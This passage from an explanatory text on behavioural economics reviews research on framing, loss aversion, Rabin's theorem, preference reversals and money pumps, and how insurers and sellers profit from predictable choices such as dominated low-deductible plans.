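| Choose an even chance of losing $200 over a sure loss of $100 | 64% | 56% |
| Buy a theatre ticket after losing $10 in cash | 88% | 90% |
| Buy a theatre ticket after losing the first one | 46% | 77% |
| Travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator | 68% | 11% |
| Travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $125 calculator | 29% | 7% |
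| After winning $30, bet $9 on a coin toss | 70% | 28% |
| After losing $30, choose a one-in-three chance of $30 over a sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

The ticket effect shrank from 42 points to 13. The calculator effect disappeared, but this is weak evidence against the original idea, because hardly anyone would make the trip at either price. Li and Feldman kept the old prices, and note that $5 is worth much less than in 1981. The last two rows are stronger evidence against Thaler's claims that people gamble more freely with money they have just won, and that after a loss they take a risk that could win it back. In 2025, large majorities declined both gambles.

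Bracketing, meaning whether people judge choices one at a time or together, can also change what they accept. Li and Feldman offered a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, and 25% accepted. When they offered 100 such tosses as a package, 49% accepted. The package earns $5,000 on average and has only about one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall. Someone who was offered the same tosses one at a time and judged each on its own could refuse them all without noticing the expected gain she had given up.

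### Does the wording carry information?

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that the two descriptions often give people different information, contrary to the usual reading of these results. A speaker is more likely to call a glass half full if he expected it to be emptier, so a listener can reasonably infer what he expected from his choice of words. In the same way, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is more than anyone expected. A person who responds to that hint isn't treating identical information differently.

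The wording may also leave out information. In the disease problem, the description of the sure programme mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, while the description of the risky programme gives both possible results. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when the sure option says that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. This result alone doesn't show that the omission causes the effect, because the longer sentence also puts gains and losses side by side, which could blur the reference point. But the effect also disappears when researchers keep the wording about saving lives and only delete the bad outcome from the risky option, which a shift of reference point can't easily explain. Kühberger sees framing effects as a product of sensible communication, not as evidence that people are irrational.

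The disease problem is weaker evidence of incoherence than it first appeared, but it is still a good example of how wording can steer choices. If listeners trust speakers to choose their words for honest reasons, a speaker with other motives can exploit that trust, however sensible the listeners are.

Results that don't depend on a speaker's hints are harder to explain this way. In the theatre problem, the two versions differ in what the person has lost, and the wording doesn't hint that the play is worse. Starlings show a comparable effect without language. Marsh and Kacelnik trained the birds to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a guaranteed four and an even chance of two or six. According to Kühberger, the birds' choices resembled those of people facing gains and losses. Both cases support the idea of a reference point, but neither is a pure test of description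 invariance, because the person's or bird's history differs as well as the presentation.

A closer test is to show the same person both descriptions. Li and Feldman asked people to rate a music subscription priced at "merely 27 cents a day" or at $100 a year, which are nearly the same price. When separate groups each saw one price, they rated the daily price 45 out of 100 and the yearly price 26. People who saw both rated them 45 and 36. The gap shrank from 19 points to 9 but remained, even though these people had the information in both descriptions. However, these are ratings, not purchases, and some people may have imagined that they could cancel a daily plan sooner.

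The paired gambles are the hardest case for the objection. The problem states every possible result, with its amount and probability. Even if the words "sure gain" hint at something good about A, that couldn't make it sensible to take A and D, because B and C offer the same chances with $10 more. Rabin and Weizsäcker also told their participants in the instructions that the two results would be added together, which answers the defence that people didn't realise this. The remaining explanation is that people didn't do the addition, or didn't think to.

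Adding the options together also shows which choice was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were very surprised to learn what their two choices came to, and nobody who saw the totals chose the worse pair. In the disease problem, however, a person who reads both versions can see that her answers conflict, but she can't learn from the comparison whether to take the sure programme or the risky one.

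## Loss aversion: how large it is and who has it

Whether people refuse a bet such as an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 depends heavily on lambda, the weight they give losses relative to gains. Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25 came from only 25 students. Eldad Yechiam, a psychologist quoted by Collins in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, points out that they argued strongly for loss aversion in their 1979 paper without reporting any experiments to support it.

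### Other reasons to refuse

A person may refuse a favourable bet because she dislikes any kind of risk, even when she can only gain. Loss aversion matters only when an outcome falls below the reference point. Researchers can therefore separate the two by comparing gambles that contain only gains with mixed gambles, which contain a gain and a loss. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and paid them according to their choices. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, although the gamble pays $7.50 on average. Yet 60% accepted a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12, which suggests that disliking risk is different from disliking losses.

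She may also refuse because refusing leaves things as they are. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, asked some people to "accept" or "reject" small bets and others to choose between the same bets and getting nothing. The average lambda was 1.00 with the first wording and 0.84 with the second.

The endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more to give up an object than they would pay for it, is weak evidence of loss aversion on its own. Economists have often attributed the effect to loss aversion because a seller loses the object and a buyer gains it, but Zeif and Yechiam found it in people who showed no loss aversion on average. Their participants wanted 4.28 experimental dollars for a lottery ticket and would pay only 2.47 for it, while their average lambda for small bets was 0.91. Across individuals, the correlation between the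 endowment effect and loss aversion was 0.17, and Chapman and colleagues found no correlation. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) did find a correlation of 0.55 among 360 European car buyers, using a model car as the object. However, they measured both with lists of steadily rising amounts, so part of the correlation could come from people responding to any such list in the same way.

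### Measuring lambda

To measure lambda, researchers look for a mixed gamble that a person finds exactly as good as no gamble. In the 1992 study, the median student reached this point when an even chance of losing 100 came with an even chance of winning 202. If value is proportional to money and both chances have the same weight, lambda is simply the gain divided by the loss:

lambda = 202 ÷ 100 = 2.02

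With the curved value function and the decision weights of 1992, the same answer gives a lower figure:

0.421 × 202^0.88 = lambda × 0.454 × 100^0.88, so lambda = 1.72

The published loss aversion estimate of 2.25 rests on students' answers to many questions. Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the formula used to calculate loss aversion rather than from differences between the people studied.

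Many surveys use a shortcut to estimate lambda. Mrkva and colleagues offered the car buyers coin tosses that won €6 on one side and lost between €2 and €7 on the other. If a buyer accepted the toss with a €2 loss but refused the one with a €3 loss, the researchers divided 6 by 3 and recorded a lambda of 2, though the buyer's true lambda could be anywhere from 2 to 3.

### An average near two, and half the population below one

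Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean lambda of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In the working-paper version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the individual estimates range from 0.04 to 23.46, with a median of 1.69, and about 94% are above 1. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, which could be chance or could mean that journals prefer larger effects.

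The choice of studies matters more. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted the same formula to the raw data from 17 articles and found an average loss aversion coefficient of 1.31.

Chapman and colleagues, by contrast, found that between 47% and 57% of people were loss tolerant in three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total. These people had a lambda below 1, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains. Among students who answered nearly the same questions, between 16% and 32% were loss tolerant. The researchers had also asked 87 economists and other experts to predict how many people would accept a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12. The experts were nearly right about the students (31% predicted, 28% actual), but they expected 30% of the general public to accept, which was half the true figure.

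The mean lambda can be near 2 even if half the people are loss tolerant. If five people have a lambda of 0.6 and five have a lambda of 3.3, the mean is 1.95. Lambda can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very loss-averse people raise the mean a lot. Most of Brown and colleagues' figures describe whole groups of participants, so the 94% above 1 doesn't mean that 94% of people are loss averse. In eleven earlier studies that classified individuals, an average of 33% were loss tolerant.

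That still leaves a gap between a third and a half. About half the studies in the meta-analysis used university populations, and Chapman and colleagues think this is the most straightforward explanation. But Brown and colleagues found higher lambdas in general-population studies than in student ones. Some of the general-population studies could hardly have detected loss tolerance, though. One Dutch survey offered people 56 gambles and reported a median lambda of 2.38, but none of the gambles lost money on average, so nobody could show a willingness to take ones that did. Chapman and colleagues did offer such gambles and found students more loss averse than the public, which suggests that both the samples and the questions matter.

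### How the questions change the answer

Walasek and Stewart argue that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. If losses in an experiment run up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $20 loss is the largest loss, while a $20 gain is near the middle of the gains. People then seem loss averse, although they may be treating gains and losses alike. When gains and losses both ran up to $20, the loss aversion disappeared.

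David Gal and Derek Rucker argued more broadly in 2018 that a preference for the status quo explains much of what looks like loss aversion. They also argued that some experiments use sums large enough to worry a student for reasons other than loss aversion. Yechiam (2018) adds that loss aversion doesn't appear for small to moderate losses.

Mrkva and colleagues replied with four surveys of 17,360 American adults, more than 3,000 of them millionaires. The median lambda was 2. Only 25% said they would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, and only 4% would accept if the possible loss was also $100. Millionaires were about as cautious, with 22% accepting the bet with the $50 loss, so lack of money is a poor explanation for this caution. The evidence was weaker at smaller stakes, with the car buyers' average lambda only 1.12 for bets with a €6 prize.

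Zeif and Yechiam then repeated the reply's tasks and got similar results, but argued that the lists produced them. The $100 list contained losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. People who stopped accepting at a random point would have an average lambda of 3.47, and the averages in Mrkva and colleagues' four surveys were between 3.3 and 3.7. Only 4% of their respondents accepted the $100 loss, whereas random stopping would have led 20% to accept it, so the similar averages don't mean that the respondents answered at random. But on such a list, a careless person appears strongly loss averse, whatever she feels about losses.

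Zeif and Yechiam used losses spread evenly above and below the gain, in random order, and found that the result depended on the stakes. The table gives the share of people who accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, and the average lambda from the surrounding questions.

| Amount won or lost | Accepted | Average lambda |
|---|---|---|
| $6, imaginary | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6, real | 68.5% | 0.64 |
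| $10, imaginary | 63.8% | not estimated |
| $20, imaginary | 49.8% | about 1 |
| $40, imaginary | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100, imaginary | 33.5% | 1.64 |

If each person had a single lambda, and the value function curved equally for gains and losses, multiplying both sides of a bet by ten wouldn't change whether someone took it. The amount does matter, so a fixed lambda of about 2 for all stakes looks wrong. Loss aversion at $100 still appeared after every change of method in this dispute, though at a lower level than the lists suggested.

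The real-money result is less decisive than it looks, because participants received $8 before they chose, so even the worst loss left them no poorer than when they arrived. Chapman and colleagues also gave participants points to lose, but they tested whether people treated the points as free money and found that a model that assumed they did fitted the choices very poorly.

### Who is loss averse

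Chapman and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability were more loss averse. The correlation was only 0.20, but cognitive ability predicted loss aversion better than income, education, age or sex did. People in the top third on a short reasoning test accepted 35% of the mixed gambles that lose money on average, while those in the bottom third accepted 60%. The top third also accepted fewer of the favourable mixed gambles (65% against 74%), so they weren't simply choosing whatever paid best.

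Mrkva and colleagues report the opposite for education: more educated people were less loss averse. In their $100 lists, the loss was never larger than the gain, so people who liked bad bets had little chance to show it, and careless people would probably seem loss averse. In Chapman and colleagues' questions, careless people might instead accept bad bets and seem loss tolerant. Carelessness could therefore explain some of the conflict between the studies, although removing the least attentive participants did not change Chapman and colleagues' main result. When Zeif and Yechiam repeated the lists, they found no correlation between education and loss aversion.

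The findings on age also differ. Loss aversion rose with age in all of Mrkva and colleagues' samples, but *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion* (Gupta and Mukherjee, 2025) pooled data on 1,120 people and found it lowest around age 51.

Loss aversion makes people refuse good bets, but it also protects them from many bad ones, so someone selling bad bets would do better with loss-tolerant customers. One of Chapman and colleagues' questions offered a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning $4 or losing $10, and 22% of people preferred the bet, which loses $3 on average. Loss-tolerant people also reported more recent gambling, more financial shocks such as losing a job, and lower savings. The survey doesn't show whether their attitude to losses caused these problems or resulted from them.

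### Rabin's theorem

A curved utility function for total wealth can't easily explain the cautious millionaires, because $50 is a trivial part of what they own. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved, as Sven Ove Hansson had in 1988, that if utility depends on total wealth, someone who refuses small favourable bets at every level of wealth must also refuse extremely favourable large ones.

Suppose a woman always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich or poor she is. Suppose also that an extra dollar never matters more to her than the one before. Then:

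1. Because she refuses, the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 she already has.
2. The last $100 accounts for at most 10/11 of the utility of her last $110, since the other $10 matter at least as much per dollar.
3. So each further $110 adds less than 10/11 of the utility that the previous $110 added.

If the last $110 of her current wealth gives her one unit of utility, all the money she could ever win adds less than 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …, or 10 units. Each $110 she loses has at least 1.1 times the utility of the $110 above it. Losing $880, or eight such steps, therefore takes away at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷, or about 11.4 units. Because this loss outweighs any possible gain, she must refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning any sum, including a billion dollars.

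Even if she would refuse the small bet only until she was $11,000 richer, the same arithmetic implies that she would refuse to risk $880 for an even chance of winning $2 million.

Hardly anyone would refuse that bet. A person who turns down the small bet across this range but takes the large one can't be maximising the expected utility of her total wealth, unless some extra dollars matter more to her than earlier ones. Whether she is incoherent depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are gains and losses, a lambda of 2 with no curvature explains both choices. The small bet has a value of 110 − 2 × 100 = −90 before we multiply by the equal chances, and the large one has a value of almost two million. She can satisfy all four axioms within each decision.

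But then the same final wealth has a different utility when her reference point changes. The theorem shows that she can be coherent over gains and losses without being coherent over final wealth. It doesn't give anyone a way to take her money, since refusing a bet is not a sure loss, but a trader can exploit the inconsistency if he can move her reference point.

### Trading with a loss-averse person

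Suppose a woman with a lambda of 2 sees a mug in a shop and would value having it as much as gaining $4. She counts the price as a loss, which weighs double, so she will pay at most $2. Once she owns the mug and thinks of it as hers, it takes $8 to make up for losing it, so she won't sell it for less. By itself, this endowment effect makes her trade too little. A dealer who only buys and sells can't profit from the gap, because he would have to buy the mug from her at $8 and sell it to her at $2.

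The dealer does better if he lets her take the mug home for a month before she pays. After that month, returning the mug feels like a loss with a weight of 8, while paying $3.50 has a weight of only 7. So she pays a price she would have refused in the shop. The dealer has steered her choice, but it isn't obvious that this harms her, since she may really have grown fond of the mug.

To impose a sure loss, he has to move her reference point back. He tells her that a refund of $2.50 is waiting in her name and that she only has to bring in the mug. If she comes to think of the refund as hers and the mug as an extra, keeping the mug means a gain of 4 and the loss of the refund, which has a weight of 5. She therefore returns the mug and ends up without it, $1 poorer than when she first entered the shop. He needs both shifts, and a customer who remembered what she had paid might well resist the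 second.

Experience seems to make some traders less loss averse. According to Mrkva and colleagues, the economist John List found in studies published in 2003 and 2004 that experienced dealers in trading cards and sports memorabilia were less reluctant to part with what they owned than inexperienced ones. Dealers expect to sell their stock, so they may not see selling it as a loss. But in 2005, Michael Haigh and List found more loss aversion among experienced stock and option traders than among inexperienced people.

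This protection may also be limited to what a person knows well. Car buyers who knew a lot about one feature, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse about that feature but not about the others. A card dealer who is hard to exploit when trading cards may therefore be as easy to exploit as anyone else when buying a car.

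## Preference reversals and money pumps tried on people

Most of the traders described so far had to move someone's reference point or reword an offer to impose a sure loss. Sometimes a trader only needs to ask a person which of two gambles she would rather play and how much each is worth to her. Many people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

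Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce this result. One student considered the following pair, in points that the experimenters later converted into money:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average payout | His price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400 |
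| Long shot | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 550 |

He chose the likely win all three times he was asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked him three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, and the table gives his final answers. A trader who knows all this can proceed as follows:

1. He sells the student the long shot for 550 points.
2. He offers to swap it for the likely win, which the student prefers.
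3. He buys the likely win back for 400 points.

The student is 150 points poorer, nobody has played a bet, and the trader can begin again.

The endowment effect may have raised the student's price of 550, since he set it as a seller. The trader can avoid this objection by giving him the long shot to start with. The trader offers 500 points for it, and the student refuses because that is below his price. The student then swaps the long shot for the likely win and sells that for 410, which is above his price of 400. He ends up with 410 points when he could have had 500.

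Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A long shot needs a much larger adjustment than a likely win, so people overprice it more. In their first experiment, students priced the long shots $3.56 above the average payout and the likely wins seven cents below it. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. One student said he looked at the odds when choosing, but only at the points at stake when naming a price.

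### How often people reverse

The first two experiments used imaginary money. Participants gave selling prices for the bets in one and buying prices in the other. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They saw every bet three times, and the experimenters reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 volunteers, seven of whom worked as dealers, bet their own money against a professional dealer. Most played with chips worth five or ten cents, and the largest loss was $82.75.

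To encourage honest prices, the dealer spun a roulette wheel to produce a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, he played it. A player therefore gained nothing by overstating his price, and could miss an offer he would have liked to accept.

| Experiment | Of those who chose the likely win, priced the long shot higher | Of those who chose the long shot, priced the likely win higher |
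|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, selling prices, own money | 81% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of choices, not of people. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely win over it.

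The casino players also faced bets that lose money on average, made by swapping the wins and losses in the favourable bets. One bet in each pair therefore carried a large but unlikely loss, and the other a small but likely one. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to price the first kind by starting from the large possible loss, and so to undervalue it. When players had chosen the bet with the large loss, they priced it as the worse of the two 76% of the time. This rules out the explanation that players overpriced every bet because they enjoyed playing, since that would have made these bets look better.

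Random slips are a poor explanation of the student results too. Suppose a student truly prefers the likely win in a share p of cases and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. To explain the answers in each of the three experiments, p × (1 − p) would have to be about 0.27 or more, but it cannot exceed 0.25. The students also rated their preferences just as strong when they went on to contradict them. They may still have found these choices harder, since Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people take significantly longer over choices that their prices contradict.

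The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' subjects had too little incentive to think carefully. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) say they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. According to Braga's (2003) review, *Preference Reversal*, one group received a fixed seven dollars, while the other played for real money. Only one answer, drawn at random, counted, so that earlier winnings couldn't affect later choices. When people chose the bet with the likely win, their prices contradicted that choice 56% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. Grether and Plott also wondered whether the word "sell" made people bargain by reflex, so they asked instead for the exact sum that was as good as the bet. They found about as many reversals.

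Other sceptics reduced preference reversals but did not eliminate them. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes, and the reversal rate fell to 45%, compared with 67% for the same bets in Grether and Plott's experiment. Robert Reilly put four dollars on each person's desk at the start, so that losses would feel real, and told some people the average payout of each bet. Giving the averages reduced reversals, but they remained common.

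The dispute over incentives continues. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined the existing data and concluded that when incentives reward honest answers, stable preferences plus random error fit as well as any model could. The casino results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because the pricing rule there was meant to reward honesty, yet people reversed mostly in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic judged that no reasonable rate of error could explain this pattern.

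### When experimenters ran the pump

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, brought arbitrage (trading on inconsistent prices) into the study of preference reversals. Braga notes that they focused on the total number of inconsistencies in both directions. That total can't distinguish a bias from random slips, which should occur in both directions.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) tested what people learn from being exploited. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), anyone whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of trades that lost money. People who faced the same bets again, and lost money each time they reversed, quickly learned to give answers that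 nobody could exploit. They also gave safer answers about new pairs of bets.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles whose prizes were experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became more consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, people learned from hypothetical examples of a money pump without losing anything. Afterwards they also put lower values on other unlikely prizes, so part of what they learned may have been that long shots are worth less than they seem, rather than that choices and prices should agree.

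Chu and Chu's rules compelled participants to trade on the answers they had given, so participants didn't agree to each trade as it came up. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people learn from a visible loss than that they would choose trades that lose them money. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary buyers seldom meet a transparent money pump outside a confidence trick, and that people probably protect themselves from these tricks with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited doorstep offers.

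Clear examples from daily life are hard to find. Contributors to an online discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, mostly proposed cases such as gambling, in which the customer may just be paying for entertainment. One contributor had heard of a man who would buy a games console, realise that he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console to friends at a loss and do the same again a few months later. If the story is true, his friends got cheap consoles without anyone having to plan the cycle.

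People may not learn to avoid inconsistent choices in markets where nobody trades against those inconsistencies. In Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), people sold bets in repeated auctions, and according to Loomes and colleagues, preference reversals became less frequent and less one-sided. But the auction itself could have caused some of this change. The seller with the lowest asking price received the second-lowest asking price, which is below what most sellers asked. If people then moved their asking prices towards the price they had just seen, prices for the long shots would have fallen furthest because they started so high. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this in their own experiment, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not decline.

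### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Someone who shows a preference reversal may rank options one way when she chooses and another way when she names prices, without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To find such a cycle, researchers have to ask for choices alone.

Gustafsson uses three cups of coffee, containing one, two and three lumps of sugar, to illustrate how a preference cycle could arise. A woman likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. She therefore takes one lump over two, and two over three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, so she takes three over one.

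In 1969, Amos Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gave 7 chances in 24 of winning $5, and each of the next four added one chance and took 25 cents off the prize, down to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Some students chose the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when they compared the first and last. Tversky had picked his eight students from a group of 18 because a first session suggested they would choose this way, so the experiment shows that such patterns can occur but not how common they are.

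He did not conclude that the students were irrational. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, he argued that a rule of thumb that saves effort may do little harm in a world that isn't arranged to exploit it.

The students answered each question many times, and their answers varied. Tversky therefore looked for cycles in what each student chose more than half the time. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected that such a pattern can come from someone who never has a cyclic preference. Suppose a man's ranking changes with his mood, and he spends a third of his time in each of these moods:

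| Mood | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, then A, then B | A | C | C |

A person whose ranking of three options changes with his mood can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. His majority choices then form a cycle, even though his ranking is consistent within each mood.

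A stricter test is to add up the three rates. Any single ranking can contain at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the total can't exceed 200%, however often the man changes his ranking. His rates add up to exactly 200%. If he chose each way 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were compatible with rankings that vary but never form a cycle.

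This shows that the evidence for cycles is weaker than it looked, but people may still have cycles that the test misses. Someone with a real cycle who follows it only 60% of the time on each of the three choices has a total of 180% and passes.

A trader may not care which explanation is right. Suppose the man's mood changes between offers and he will pay a dollar to swap to whatever he currently prefers. The trader can offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, repeating each offer until the man accepts. After about four and a half offers on average, the man is back to A and three dollars poorer. But he has changed his mind between trades, so the loss isn't evidence that his preferences were incoherent at any one time.

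### A pump for the common-ratio choices

The evidence that people violate independence is much firmer. In the common-ratio pair, most people chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Suppose a woman has both preferences and holds a ticket for a two-stage lottery. She has a 25% chance of getting through the first stage, and if she does, the ticket pays 3,000.

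1. Before the first stage, a trader offers her a 20% chance of 4,000 in place of her 25% chance of 3,000, for a fee of 10. She accepts. Her new ticket gives her an 80% chance of 4,000 if she gets through.
2. If she gets through, he offers to replace the 80% chance with a certain 3,000, for another 10. She accepts again.

| First stage | Chance | If she refuses both offers | If she accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
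| She goes out | 75% | 0 | −10 |
| She gets through | 25% | 3,000 | 2,980 |

She is worse off in every case. The trader could charge much more, too. Under the 1992 formulas with the median parameters, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about as much to her as a sure 2,270, so she would pay up to about 730 for the second swap.

She will accept the first swap only if she judges it by the overall odds. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents in their two-stage game reasoned as if they had already passed the first stage. If she did the same, she would refuse the swap, so the trader has to describe it without mentioning the stages.

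#### Looking ahead

She can also escape by planning ahead. If she expects to pay for the certain 3,000 once she is through, the first swap can only bring her back to her original ticket with less money, so she refuses it.

Gustafsson replies by designing pumps in which people pay because they foresee the later trades. His method could work as follows with the common-ratio prizes. The woman's ticket now has an 80% chance of turning into a 25% chance of 3,000, and a 20% chance of turning into an 80% chance of 4,000. In the first case, the trader will offer to swap it for a 20% chance of 4,000, and in the second, for a certain 3,000. Either swap costs 10, and she knows that she will accept. At the start, the trader also offers not to propose either swap if she pays him 5.

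| What she does | Chance of 4,000 | Chance of 3,000 | Chance of nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | 16% | 20% | 64% | 0 |
| Waits and accepts the later swap | 16% | 20% | 64% | 10 |
| Pays to be left alone | 16% | 20% | 64% | 5 |

The later swaps would leave her with the same chances and 10 less in money. She foresees this, so she pays the 5, although she could have kept the ticket without paying.

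This argument works only if she prefers more money to less when the chances are the same, which hardly anyone would dispute. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the preferences in Allais's example, accepts an even stronger principle.

Paying at the start also ends the dealing, so the argument doesn't require a person to predict that she would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson discusses another pump that repeats its offers when she refuses them. That pump does require this prediction, and she may have no good reason to believe it.

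#### Sticking to a plan

The woman could instead decide before the first stage to take the 80% chance of 4,000 and refuse to swap back. In the original pump, she then pays one fee and gets the 20% chance she wanted. In the redesigned pump, she can decide to refuse both later swaps and keep her ticket without paying anything.

Gustafsson objects that once she is through the first stage, she has to act against her current preference to refuse the certain 3,000. He makes the same objection to resolute people with cyclic preferences. But her plan saves her money over the whole sequence, so someone who judges plans as wholes will think the refusal sensible.

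#### What people do instead

In the experiments, people changed their answers and showed little sign of using either escape. After the paid experiment in 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students, all of whom had reversed at least once, and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so when the experimenter explained how she could use a money pump to take their points. Chu and Chu's participants also stopped giving the answers that had cost them money. None of these people needed to foresee a series of trades or stick to a plan, because someone had already shown them the loss.

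The other two students in the interviews refused to change their answers, even after hearing about the pump, and insisted that the answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Another comment from the interviews suggests why the conflict might not trouble someone. One student admitted that he used inconsistent methods to choose and to price, but he thought them sound enough for betting and said he wouldn't change them.

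## How sellers profit from predictable choices

The experimenters who studied preference reversals had to collect people's choices and prices before they could exploit anyone. Businesses can exploit people more easily by offering a menu that includes a bad option, charging a customer until she cancels, or designing a web page so that refusing takes longer than accepting.

### Health plans that cost more in every case

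An insurance deductible is the amount a customer pays of her own bills before the insurer pays anything. Suppose an employer offers two plans that cover the same treatment with the same doctors and pay everything above the deductible. The table shows what an employee would spend in a year, including the premium.

| Medical bills | $500 deductible, $1,600 premium | $1,000 deductible, $1,000 premium |
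|---|---|---|
| None | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $2,100 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,100 | $2,000 |

A buyer who chooses the health plan with the lower deductible pays $600 more in premiums and can save at most $500 in return. Even in a year of serious illness, she ends up at least $100 worse off than she would have been with the other plan, so no amount of risk aversion can justify her choice.

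*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered a large menu of health plans. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was financially worse than an otherwise identical plan with a high one. Most employees, and especially those with low incomes, chose one of these dominated plans, and the excess spending came to 24% of their premiums. Some low-income employees may have had a reason, since they could spread a premium over the year but might have been unable to find $1,000 at once for a deductible.

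Other firms have the same problem. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the lower-deductible one at roughly half of the employers they examined that offered both. This can happen without anyone intending it. If employees who expect large bills mostly choose the low deductible, the cost of covering them can push up its premium until the plan is a bad deal even for them.

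### Paying too much for protection

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most home insurance customers also chose low deductibles, even though these cost far more than they saved on average. For example, if a household pays $100 a year to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, and 4% of such households make a claim each year, the lower deductible saves 0.04 × $500 = $20 a year on average. The household therefore loses an average of $80 a year, although it comes out $400 ahead in a year with a claim.

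Ordinary risk aversion can't explain such a purchase, since the homeowner with square-root utility would pay only about five cents more than the $20. When Sydnor fitted a standard model to the customers' choices, it implied implausibly strong risk aversion, much as Rabin's theorem predicts.

Prospect theory does better, depending on how the customer thinks of the premium. Under the 1992 formulas with the median parameters, a 4% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.097. If she counts both the premium and the possible $500 as losses, she will pay about $35 to remove the risk. If the premium disappears into a larger bill and only the $500 feels like a loss, she will pay much more:

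(2.25 × 0.097 × 500^0.88)^(1/0.88) = about $89

An insurer can therefore charge more for a low deductible by adding it to a bill the customer already expects to pay.

Insurance on the house itself is harder to judge. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that American homeowners' expected losses are 26% to 43% of their premiums, depending on the adjustments, and attributes the gap to risk aversion. These homeowners pay about 2.3 to 3.8 times their expected losses, whereas the homeowner with square-root utility would pay at most 1.6 times hers. But a homeowner who feared losing her house more could coherently pay the higher price. The gap also isn't all profit, because insurers have to pay their staff and prepare for years with many disasters.

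### Contracts that renew themselves

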